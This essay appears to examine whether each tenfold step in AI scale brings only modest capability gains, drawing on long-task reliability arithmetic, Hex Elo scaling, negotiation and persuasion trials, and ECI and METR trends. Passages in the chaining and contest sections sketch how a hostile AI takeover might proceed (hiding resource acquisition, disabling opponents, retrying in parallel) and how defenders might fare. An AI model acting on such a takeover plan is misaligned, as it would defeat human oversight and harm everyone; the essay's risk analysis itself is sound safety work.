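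When a task is a chain of similar steps, improving accuracy by less than one percentage point per step can make an unreliable model fairly dependable. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes a 100-step task about 37 percent of the time, because 0.99^100 is about 0.37. At 99.9 percent per step, it succeeds about 90 percent of the time.

How suddenly success on a long task rises with model size depends on how fast scale reduces errors. Suppose each tenfold increase in size halves the error rate per step. Raising accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent then takes more than three such increases, and the first three raise success on the 100-step task from 37 percent to 61, 78 and 88 percent. Each increase roughly replaces the success rate with its square root, so no task, however long, could gain more than about 25 points from one tenfold increase. A longer task delays the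 rise without making it steeper. Starting from 99.5 percent accuracy per step, success on a 1,000-step task would go from 0.7 percent to 8, 29 and 54 percent. If each tenfold increase in size cut errors tenfold instead, the largest possible gain would be about 70 points. A long task therefore produces a sudden jump only if errors fall rapidly or the model gains a skill it was missing.

The arithmetic assumes that steps fail independently and that one failure ruins the task. If failures cluster, so that a model gets some tasks entirely right and others badly wrong, it will complete more tasks than the multiplication implies. The ability to correct mistakes matters even more. A model that makes a mistake on 1 step in 100 but repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes has an effective reliability of 99.9 percent per step.

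### Measurements on long tasks

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the chaining argument into a formula for the longest task a model can manage. If it gets each step right with probability p, the number of steps it can complete with overall success rate s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

The task length H at which a model has an even chance of success is about 7 steps if it gets each step right 90 percent of the time, 69 steps at 99 percent and 693 at 99.9 percent. When accuracy is already high, small improvements therefore increase H greatly. The research organisation METR tracks the length of tasks that AI can complete, which could keep growing even while accuracy on single steps improves by less and less.

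They then tested models on a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. Each model received a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. In every turn they named one word, and the model had to look up that word's number and add it to a running total. They used two families of openly available models, Qwen3 with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 with 4 to 27 billion, and had them answer without writing out their reasoning.

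All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, the largest Qwen3, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. Larger models lasted considerably longer than smaller ones, a difference that first-turn accuracy barely showed, and there was no sign that the benefit of size was shrinking. Sinha and colleagues did not fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes per family, covering less than a tenfold range.

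Accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on, contrary to the formula's assumption. To find out why, the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns and found that models made more errors after seeing their own apparent mistakes. Larger models were no less prone to this, but models trained to reason at length before answering didn't have the problem.

Reasoning made far more difference than size. Without it, DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, couldn't reliably add even four numbers in one go, while R1, the reasoning version of the same model, managed over 100. Among the leading reasoning models of mid-2025, GPT-5 handled 2,176 steps with at least 80 percent accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the formula held exactly, GPT-5's reliability would be about 99.99 percent per step and Claude's about 99.95, a difference that few benchmarks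 could detect, but GPT-5 could carry out a task five times as long. Systems that seem nearly equal on short questions may therefore differ greatly on long tasks, which weakens the premise that a newcomer's rivals are almost as capable.

The paper says that success on this addition task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. An agent doing such work chooses among many actions, can often reach the goal by more than one route, and can sometimes undo a mistake. The single-turn test is also easier than it looks, because a model could in principle add the numbers in parallel instead of one after another.

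### Which activities behave like chains

Performance on much paid work is closer to an average across its parts. A translation with one bad sentence in fifty is still useful, and an editor can fix that sentence. Employers can also give AI the parts of a job it does well and have people do the rest. Barak's gentle curve fits this kind of work.

His essay also contains a counterexample, the self-driving car, where the chain slows AI down. He points out that cars able to handle 90 or even 99 percent of situations can remain unfit for unsupervised driving for a long time. If a journey includes 100 situations and the car mishandles 1 in 100, nearly two in three journeys will include a mistake.

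Programming falls in between, because a large project has many steps, but tests reveal errors and the programmer can go back. Breaking into computer systems also takes several stages that must all work, but an attacker can often try again elsewhere. If one attempt in 100 succeeds, and the attempts are independent, 100 attempts have a 63 percent chance of at least one success. An attacker who can retry with little effort can therefore benefit from a skill long before it is reliable. Krajewski and colleagues found a related effect on programming problems, where the benefit of extra tries grew with the model's training compute.

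A takeover attempt would probably depend largely on completing a chain of steps. An AI system would have to obtain computing power and money without being detected, defeat or disable those who tried to stop it, and then keep its own electricity and hardware running. It would need to succeed at most of these steps, and doing so would still not give it most of the power. Its opponents would try to stop it for good after any mistake they noticed, so it couldn't count on being able to repair errors or start again. They could also add steps by adding safeguards.

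For a long time this protects humanity, because a system could be excellent at four of the necessary skills and still have almost no chance of overpowering humanity. But for the same reason, its chance could go from negligible to serious within one tenfold step, as in the table of five skills, while average benchmark scores rose at their usual pace. The undertaking would be less like a single chain if an AI had several routes to power, moved slowly enough to correct its errors, or ran many attempts at once, and any of these would allow it to succeed at lower reliability. Nobody has measured how reliable each stage would need to be. Evaluators can test the stages separately, which would give earlier warning than waiting for a complete attempt, but only for the routes they have thought of.

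## Contests and trials that compare models of different sizes

Benchmarks score a model on its own, but a struggle for power involves an opponent who is also trying to win. Researchers have measured how much extra scale helps against an opponent most precisely in board games, where they can train hundreds of players and count the wins. They have also run randomised trials in which people work or argue with models of different scales.

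### Hex and the odds of winning

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones trained programs to play Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells, each trying to connect a different pair of opposite sides. Jones used small boards, three to nine cells across. The programs were trained with AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns only by playing against itself. The program searches through possible continuations, using a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning.

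Jones measured skill in Elo ratings, the system chess federations use. Only the difference between two ratings means anything. A player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as one and a draw as a half. A lead of 400 points gives odds of ten to one, or a win rate of about 91 percent. In chess, that is roughly the gap between a grandmaster and a strong club player.

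In Hex, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that larger boards took more compute to master, but the gain per tenfold increase was the same on all of them. This is Barak's formula with Elo as the measure of capability, and his unknown slope b is here about 500 points per tenfold increase in compute.

Jones also gave the rule of thumb that a player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two-thirds of the games. He explained this with a toy model in which each player gets random strategies in proportion to its compute and uses its best one, and the better strategy always wins. The odds of winning then equal the ratio of compute, because each strategy is equally likely to be the best. A player with twice as many strategies as its opponent holds the best one two times in three, and a player with ten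 times as many holds it ten times in eleven, so it wins about 91 percent of games.

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, write the general relation as

odds of winning = (ratio of compute)^α.

The rule of thumb corresponds to α = 1, but they calculate about 1.3 from Jones's Hex results. For their own AlphaZero players, trained on the board games Connect Four and Pentago, the exponent was only 0.55 in both games. They don't know why it is so much higher for Hex, but the reason may be the game itself or that Jones made his networks deeper as well as wider. When they varied model size but gave every player the same number of training steps, the exponent was about 0.88. The table shows what these exponents mean in games.

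| What grows | α | Elo per tenfold step | Win rate with 2 times as much | With 10 times | With 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, Connect Four and Pentago | 0.55 | 220 | 59% | 78% | 93% |
| Model size, Connect Four and Pentago | 0.88 | 350 | 65% | 88% | 98% |
| Training compute, Jones's rule of thumb | 1 | 400 | 67% | 91% | 99% |
| Training compute, Hex at 500 points per step | 1.25 | 500 | 70% | 95% | 99.7% |

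Neumann and Gros tested their networks on positions from a program that plays perfectly, and the networks' loss on those positions was a poor predictor of how their playing strength grew.

### When only one contest matters

A player that wins 91 percent of games has an even larger advantage over a match. The weaker player has a 9 percent chance of winning a single game but less than a 1 percent chance of winning a best-of-five, because the stronger player's advantage applies again in every game.

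Luck matters more in a single decisive contest, but the loser gets no chance to learn from it. If people had only one chance to stop a hostile system, using an older one with a tenth of its compute, they would lose ten times in eleven under Jones's rule. Repeated attempts can also help the weaker side, such as a hacker who can keep retrying. By the same rule, a hostile system with a tenth of the defenders' compute would have a 61 percent chance of winning at least once in ten independent attempts. The danger posed by a tenfold gap therefore depends on how often each side has to win.

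All these figures assume that the players start from equal positions, which is the best reason not to apply them to an AI takeover. Hex gives both sides the same stones and a full view of the board. An AI system trying to seize power would start on hardware that other people own, with no legal authority and no power stations. A starting handicap can cancel a rating lead, and a strong chess player who gives away enough pieces will lose to a weak one. Nobody knows how many rating points humanity's head start is worth. Opponents can also work together. In Jones's toy model, ten players, each with a tenth of the large player's compute, would match it if they pooled their strategies.

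Other differences favour the stronger side. Hex has a short list of legal moves, whereas in a real conflict the more capable side may find a move that its opponent didn't know was possible. Simple games also have a ceiling on skill, while politics and war have no obvious one. The largest Connect Four players came within ten Elo points of perfect play, after which extra parameters stopped helping and smaller players could catch up.

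Elo ratings also assume that strength is a single quantity, so that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A beats C even more reliably. This assumption fails when strategies beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. A system with a high rating might still have an opponent that reliably beats it, and Barak's point about uneven skills suggests this could happen with language models too.

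### Trading training for thinking time

An AlphaZero player can search more or fewer continuations before it moves. Jones found that each tenfold increase in training compute let a player reach the same strength with about a fifteenth of the computation during play, until almost no search was left to cut.

This helps people defending themselves with an older system, provided they have the hardware to let it think longer. But the longer search takes fifteen times as much compute on every move, whereas training is done once, so keeping up this way takes a lot of compute in a long contest. If the developer of the new system also has the most hardware for running it, longer thinking widens that developer's lead.

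Language models trained to reason before answering show a similar trade-off, and in the addition experiments by Sinha and colleagues, reasoning mattered far more than size. A tenfold gap in training compute therefore doesn't show which model is stronger unless one also knows how much compute each uses for reasoning.

### Bargaining between models

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude models trade their belongings for them in an office marketplace. Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest.

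People with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Both differences are about a fifth of the market's median price of $12. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bicycle for $38, and Opus sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $65. These advantages are useful, but they didn't let Opus take everything the other side had. Anthropic gives no parameter counts for the two models, so nobody outside the company can say how many tenfold steps in size separate them.

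The people with the weaker agent mostly didn't notice their disadvantage. They rated their deals as fair as others rated theirs, and of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. This was a pilot among volunteers in a friendly market, but it is some evidence against the idea that small capability gains give people time to respond, since people can't respond to a disadvantage they don't notice.

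When both sides gain from a deal, better models can also capture more of the possible joint profit. In the simulated supply chains of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), the weakest tier of models captured 91.0 percent of that profit, the middle tier 96.4 percent and the strongest 98.9 percent. Each move up a tier cut the uncaptured profit by more than half, though the total gain was under 8 percentage points. These percentages measure the two sides' combined profit, and a stronger model can still take a larger share of it.

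### Professionals working with AI

Barak's claim was about jobs, so trials with professionals test it most directly. Merali (2024) recruited 300 professional translators for *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, and they completed 1,800 short tasks. Each translator worked either alone or with one of 13 language models that differed in training compute. With each tenfold increase in compute, translators finished 12.3 percent faster and their grades rose 0.25 points on a seven-point scale, or 0.18 standard deviations. Their earnings per minute, including bonuses for quality, rose 16.1 percent.

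Larger models helped the slower translators much more than the faster ones. A tenfold step saved the slower half 21.1 percent of their time and the faster half only 4.9 percent. The tasks took about ten minutes each, and translation suits language models unusually well, so other work might show smaller gains.

A second trial with the same main title, Merali (2025), *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, covered over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, again with 13 models. A tenfold increase in training compute was associated with about 6 percent less time per task, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect (p ≈ 0.31). A year of general progress, which combines more compute with better methods, saved about 8 percent, with stronger statistical evidence (p ≈ 0.04). Merali attributes 56 percent of the yearly gain to compute and the rest to better algorithms, but this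 split is also imprecise because it depends on the compute estimate.

Taken alone, these figures support Barak, since a tenfold step saves a consultant only a minute or two on a 25-minute task. But Merali also had experts grade the models' unaided work on the analytical and writing tasks, and those grades rose by 0.51 points with each tenfold step. The best models scored above 6 out of 7, while professionals working alone averaged 3.52.

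Professionals working with a model averaged a grade of about 4.35 whichever model they had. They improved the drafts of weak models and made those of the strongest models worse. A grade of 5 or more doubled their pay, so many would probably have earned more by handing in the best models' answers unchanged.

A trial of people with AI assistance can show almost no benefit from scale even when the systems themselves improve considerably. The combined result of person and AI may suit forecasts about employment but not about takeover, because an AI system acting against people's wishes would not have a human edit its work.

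Merali found much smaller benefits from AI on tasks that needed several steps with outside software, such as building a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. This is limited evidence about whether scale helps with the kind of action a takeover would require, because participants used the models through a plain chat window with limited tool access. The trial didn't test what the models could do if they operated the software themselves. The tasks also took less than an hour, far less than the projects that current AI agents attempt.

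### Persuasion

Persuasion bears more directly on power, since an AI that can talk people into helping it needs fewer resources of its own. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared the shift with that of a control group.

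Each tenfold increase in training compute added 1.59 percentage points of persuasion (95 percent interval 1.07 to 2.13). To separate the effect of scale from that of later training, the researchers gave a set of openly available models the same conversational training. A tenfold increase in compute added 1.83 points among those models. Among models that companies had finished with their own methods, the estimate was 0.32 points (interval −1.18 to 1.85), so scale had no reliable effect there.

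A March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, while xAI's Grok 3 moved them by 9.1 despite having roughly twelve times the estimated training compute. In a direct comparison, the March version of GPT-4o also moved opinions 3.5 points more than an August 2024 version thought to be the same size. That difference in post-training had a larger effect than the fitted line predicts for a hundredfold increase in compute.

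Post-training also let a small model catch up. The researchers trained a second model to predict which reply would change someone's mind, then had Llama 3.1 8B, with 8 billion parameters, produce at least a dozen replies at each turn and send the most promising. Its persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, matching the older GPT-4o, which was trained with an estimated fifty times as much compute. As in Hex, extra computation during the contest made up for less training. This kind of catching up keeps rivals close in capability, as the argument from modest steps requires, but it also makes strong persuasion available to many more people.

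The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites GPT-4.5 as an example of scaling that may not have been worthwhile in practice. OpenAI discontinued the model even though its technical gains matched the scaling laws. In the persuasion trials, GPT-4.5 also did slightly worse than the newer GPT-4o, despite having more than five times the estimated compute.

A gain of 1.6 points per step is substantial compared with the differences between human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared leading models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. Ordinary participants acting as persuaders moved opinions by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3 after choosing the issues and researching them for about eight hours.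 The AI models averaged about 13 points. In the main analysis, none of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was higher than the AI average.

The debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written. Afterwards they reached 9.7 points, the best result of any human group. Ordinary people and coached champions were therefore only 5 points apart, about the gain expected from three tenfold increases in scale on the line from the 2025 trials. The comparison is rough, because the two projects used different issues and control groups, and the 2026 trials did not vary scale. But it shows how a series of small gains can take AI from ordinary human performance past the best people without a single large jump. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar shift.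 Models released in late 2025 were more persuasive than actual campaign advertisements, whereas earlier work had found older models about equal to them.

The AI's advantage in the 2026 trials came mostly from speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and pace, it tied with the coached debaters. Opinions moved more when a persuader made more factual claims, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Limiting how much a system can write might therefore remove its advantage where the people in charge control the channel.

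The advantage also held for donations, at least small ones. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with people who had talked about something unrelated, they gave 21 pence more after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 and 7 pence more after talking with professional fundraisers.

Five to ten months later, the AI's influence on participants' political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' influence was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. The participants were paid volunteers talking in text to strangers, with little at stake. An AI seeking power would need some people to make sacrifices or do forbidden things, and these trials did not test that.

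## The record of frontier models from 2023 to 2026

Barak based his premise on two released products, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Released models are a more direct test of it than small training experiments, because they are the systems people would have to face or use to defend themselves. They are also harder to interpret, because the companies with the strongest models no longer publish those models' sizes.

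### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

In *The shape of AGI*, Barak puts the training compute of GPT-3.5 at about 10^23 FLOP and that of GPT-4 at about 10^25. Both numbers are outside estimates. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 omits the model's size and training compute, and OpenAI hasn't released those figures for GPT-3.5 either.

The GPT-4 Technical Report compares GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on exams written for people. On the American bar exam for new lawyers, GPT-3.5 scored 213 out of 400, near the 10th percentile of human candidates, and GPT-4 scored 298, near the 90th. In AP Calculus BC, an exam for strong high-school students, the score rose from 1 to 4 out of 5. On some other exams the two models scored the same, with 5 out of 5 in AP Art History, 2 out of 5 in AP English Literature and 4 out of 6 on the writing section of the GRE, a test for admission to graduate school. In programming contests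 on the site Codeforces, both ranked in the bottom 5 percent.

Barak stresses this overlap and points to a similar mixture in ordinary benchmarks, in trick questions about facts and in random systems of one to four linear equations. Overlap is a fair description of the whole list, but individual skills may show a much sharper change. The newer model comfortably passed the bar exam, which the older one had failed badly. Percentiles make the change look larger than raw scores do, because human candidates' scores cluster together and a 40 percent rise in the score was enough to overtake most of them.

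Nobody outside OpenAI can check how much compute was used to train the models, so it is unclear how much of this difference came with a single tenfold increase. Barak estimates that their training compute differs by a factor of 100, or two tenfold increases. But if training GPT-3.5 took ten times as much compute as he estimated, the entire difference came with one tenfold increase.

### A common scale for models

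Exams stop being useful once models get nearly everything right, so comparing models across several years takes a scale that joins many tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for this purpose. As Epoch AI explains in its account of the method, the index draws on 41 benchmarks and works out how hard each one is from the models that have taken more than one of them. In simplified notation, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

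score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D))).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how steeply scores rise with capability. A computer program fits C, D and s to all the results together. Elo ratings use the same kind of curve, with an opponent in place of the benchmark, and in both systems only the differences between ratings are meaningful. Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, June 2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025). In theory, a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

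The index has weaknesses that matter here. It may give a low rating to a model that is excellent in one field and ordinary elsewhere. Developers can train for particular benchmarks, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of openly available models do so more aggressively. Ratings also shift slightly whenever new results come in.

In Epoch AI's September 2026 table, the first version of GPT-4 has a rating of 126, with a 90 percent interval from 121 to 130. Three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo have ratings between 113 and 118. The gap is 8 to 13 points, or 4 to 7 points per tenfold step if Barak's hundredfold estimate is right.

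### What size adds in open models

Openly available models are better evidence for the claim about model size itself, because their developers publish parameter counts. The next table uses ratings from the same Epoch AI data. The last column scales each gain to a tenfold increase in size, assuming that ratings rise linearly with the logarithm of size.

| Family | Parameters compared | ECI | Gain per tenfold increase in size |
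|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder (2023) | 1.3 and 33 billion | 63 and 96 | 23 |
| LLaMA (2023) | 7 and 65 billion | 96 and 110 | 14 |
| Llama 2 (2023) | 7 and 70 billion | 98 and 114 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (2024) | 3 and 32 billion | 107 and 119 | 12 |
| Llama 3 (2024) | 8 and 70 billion | 116 and 123 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | 8 and 70 billion | 115 and 125 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | 70 and 405 billion | 125 and 129 | 5 |

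Meta trained every size of Llama 2 on the same amount of text, so a model ten times larger also used ten times the training compute. That tenfold increase added 15 points, more than the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The gains look smaller among the stronger models, which would fit Barak's argument, but the intervals are wide, running from 89 to 105 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The 34-billion-parameter version also has a slightly lower rating than the 13-billion-parameter one.

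Ratings rose at least as much with time as with model size. Llama 3 8B, released nine months after Llama 2, has a higher rating than the largest Llama 2, which is almost nine times its size. Meta's 70-billion-parameter models went from 114 in July 2023 to 127 in December 2024. Google's Gemma 4 31B, from April 2026, is rated level with o1, OpenAI's best model at the end of 2024. Some of this improvement came from more training text, and so more compute, and some may have come from training for the benchmarks, but size is a poor guide to ability here too.

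### GPT-4.5 and the turn to reasoning

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It was a large scale-up of the older kind of model, which answers without first writing out a long chain of reasoning. OpenAI described it as its largest chat model so far but did not publish its size or training compute. Many users found the improvement small given how much more it cost.

GPT-4.5's rating of 138 is 11 points above the original GPT-4 and 8 above the newest GPT-4o at the time. It is also 2 points above Epoch AI's trend line for leading non-reasoning models, so GPT-4.5 did rather well for a model of its kind. It disappointed because other models had already passed it. OpenAI's o1 had reached 143 two months earlier, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached 142 three days earlier. Even o3-mini, which OpenAI sold as a small, cheap reasoning model, had a rating of 141. In April, OpenAI's own GPT-4.1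 matched GPT-4.5's rating.

The models that overtook it were reasoning models, which learned to work through a problem at length before answering. Their developers trained them with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Two pairs of openly available models give a rough estimate of the gain when size stays the same. DeepSeek-R1 is rated 6.6 points above DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built from, and in July 2025 the version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B that reasons before answering was rated 5.7 points above the version that doesn't.

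Epoch AI finds that the best rating rose by 6 points a year before reasoning models and by 14 points a year after the first of them appeared in September 2024. On the earlier trend, the best model in August 2025 would have been rated about 138. GPT-5 was rated 150, nearly two years ahead of that trend. This is the clearest break from continuous progress in the record. It came from a change of method, and a forecaster who knew only the scaling laws would have had no reason to expect it. However, an earlier Epoch AI analysis found that progress sped up with reasoning models on only three of four measures of capability. The exception was the benchmark WeirdML V2.

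Even this break did not put any one model far above the rest at release. The two largest jumps in Epoch AI's series came from the first reasoning models, which beat the previous record by 6.6 points, and the full version of o1, which added another 6 points three months later. From then until Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026 with a rating of 162, no record beat the previous one by more than 3.2 points. Epoch AI rated OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at 167, against a trend line at about 165. For public models, then, there is good evidence that when a new model is released, others are almost as capable, at least on average across benchmarks.

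### Time horizons

METR measures a model's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete, using the procedure described in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It has over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it pays skilled people to do most of them and times their work. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve showing how the chance of success changes with task length. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. Task length is the time a task takes a person, and models usually finish much faster.

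*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists the main values in the series, shown here beside each model's ECI.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds | 113 to 118 (versions of 2023 and 2024) |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 126 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 143 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 150 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 155 |

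*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. It found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, mainly because models had become more reliable and better at recovering from their mistakes. With a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, though in March it corrected an error that had inflated the recent values.

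A model with a 50 percent success rate on a set of tasks may complete some of them every time and others never. GPT-5 always completes about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always fails another third, and sometimes completes the rest. Retrying therefore helps with only some of the tasks a model fails at first, and a hostile system that can retry gains less than it would if its failures were independent.

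METR's series of time-horizon estimates has become hard to extend. Its confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and few remained that could set an upper limit. METR considers any value above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated certain runs.

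Critics doubt that METR's tasks resemble real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR compares models with a small and unrepresentative group of people on artificial tasks. He also cites METR's own concessions that a computer can score every answer, no other agent takes part, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. The conditions these tasks omit vary in their relevance to ordinary jobs, but they include most of what makes a takeover difficult.

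In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's trend with records of how OpenAI's staff use AI in their research. Between June and October 2026, the length of tasks that AI completed there at an 80 percent success rate grew far more slowly than an extrapolation of METR's chart implies. Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic, so his result may not hold for every company. But it is consistent with METR's finding that models do worse on messier tasks. METR also expects the length of tasks that models can complete to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work.

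### How much one tenfold step is worth

These series allow a rough estimate of the slope that Barak left open. The value of a tenfold step in effective compute is

points per step = points per year / log10(yearly growth in effective compute).

By common estimates, the training compute of leading models grows about fivefold a year, and better algorithms make training three to six times as efficient each year. Together, these estimates imply that effective compute grows 15 to 30 times a year, or by 1.2 to 1.5 factors of ten. Since frontier scores rise 14 to 15 ECI points a year, each tenfold increase in effective compute corresponds to roughly 10 to 13 points.

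o1 and Claude Opus 4.6, released 14 months apart, differ by 12 points on Epoch AI's index, so they illustrate a step of that size. Between them, the time horizon on METR's tasks grew eighteenfold, from 40 minutes to 12 hours, though the uncertainty interval for Opus 4.6 is consistent with growth of about 8 to 100 times. The eighteenfold growth is much larger than a 12-point gain would have implied when Epoch AI launched the index. At that time, 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon, so 12 points would have meant a little more than a fivefold increase.

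The gap can also be seen in scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, for which Epoch AI reports the results of two small versions of GPT-5. The weaker one, at 139 points on the index, solved 8 percent, and the stronger one, 3 points higher, solved 19 percent. In the index's formula, that corresponds to a steepness s of about 0.3. If the curve continued in the same way, a gain of 12 points would take a model from 8 percent to nearly 80. Two models are thin evidence for a whole curve, but it is clear enough that a modest gain on the index can separate a model that usually fails at something from one that usually succeeds.

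The estimate depends heavily on uncertain inputs. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the recent acceleration of METR's series, estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, which makes a step worth 14 points. Some analyses of how quickly small models catch up with older large ones find much faster algorithmic progress. If algorithms became twenty times as efficient each year, a step would be worth 7 points. At the pace before reasoning models, 6 points a year, the same growth in effective compute gives 4 or 5 points a step.

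The method also credits scale with improvements that had other causes. The usual figures for algorithmic gains come mostly from training models to predict text, whereas the ECI also rises when a model learns to reason or gets longer to think. The estimate averages everything that changed in a year when effective compute also grew, so a developer who increased only a model's size would probably gain less.

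### Claude Mythos Preview

The sharpest dispute over whether a single model departed from the trend concerned Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced the model in spring 2026 and has not published its size. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that the model's results "substantially exceeded" earlier trends in cyber capability. In March, METR measured an early version's time horizon at at least 16 hours, the most its tasks can measure, and some people said Mythos had broken the chart.

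Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that large language models are unreliable, disagreed in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He pointed out that METR's headline figure covers only software and requires success only half the time, and that many of METR's tasks remain unsolved at 80 or 95 percent reliability. He thought much of the recent gain came from tools such as code interpreters and programs that check a model's work. He added, citing a graph by Ramez Naam, that Mythos was not far off the trend on the broader ECI.

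Marcus and UK AISI can both be right, because the ECI averages over many fields and UK AISI was measuring one. But the average was also in doubt, because Epoch AI's September table has no rating for Mythos Preview and the claim about the ECI rests on outside estimates. Benjamin Todd noted that Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, probably with a larger set of internal benchmarks, and that on this version Mythos brought about six months of progress in 2.2 months. A reader replied that the outside estimates use the same Anthropic data. If so, the two readings differ only in where one draws the trend line.

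At the industry's usual pace, six months of progress is about 7 points, well short of a tenfold step on the estimate above. So even on the less reassuring reading, Mythos is not a leap to an entirely different level. But for anyone defending a computer network, its cybersecurity rating matters much more than its average.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) drew on evidence from inside the company. It found that Anthropic's ratings on the company's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who looked only at public models could still have seen a single jump at Mythos and an unchanged rate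 of progress otherwise. The ratings of unreleased models rule out that interpretation. Anthropic finished training three of these unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

On this evidence, progress since Mythos looks steep and fairly smooth. That supports the view that progress is continuous, but it gives little support to the view that it is modest, and it weakens the link between progress and scale. Outsiders cannot check much of this evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify.

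### Skills that leapt while the index rose smoothly

Some results fit poorly with the view that capabilities improve in small steps. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules a player has to work out by playing, and people can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30 percent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test.

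Opus 4.6 and Astra are about 12 ECI points apart. Using the index's formula with the steepness estimated from FrontierMath, a gap that size would have raised the score from 0.5 percent to roughly 20 percent at most. The actual gain was more than three times the predicted gain. A steeper curve would fit, but nobody could have known the steepness in March, when every model scored near zero.

Astra also scored 99.9 percent on the test with a harness that includes OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The gap between Astra's scores with the two harnesses, tested on the same day, was larger than the gap between Opus 5 and Astra. A defender who had tested Astra with only the first harness would have badly underestimated its capabilities.

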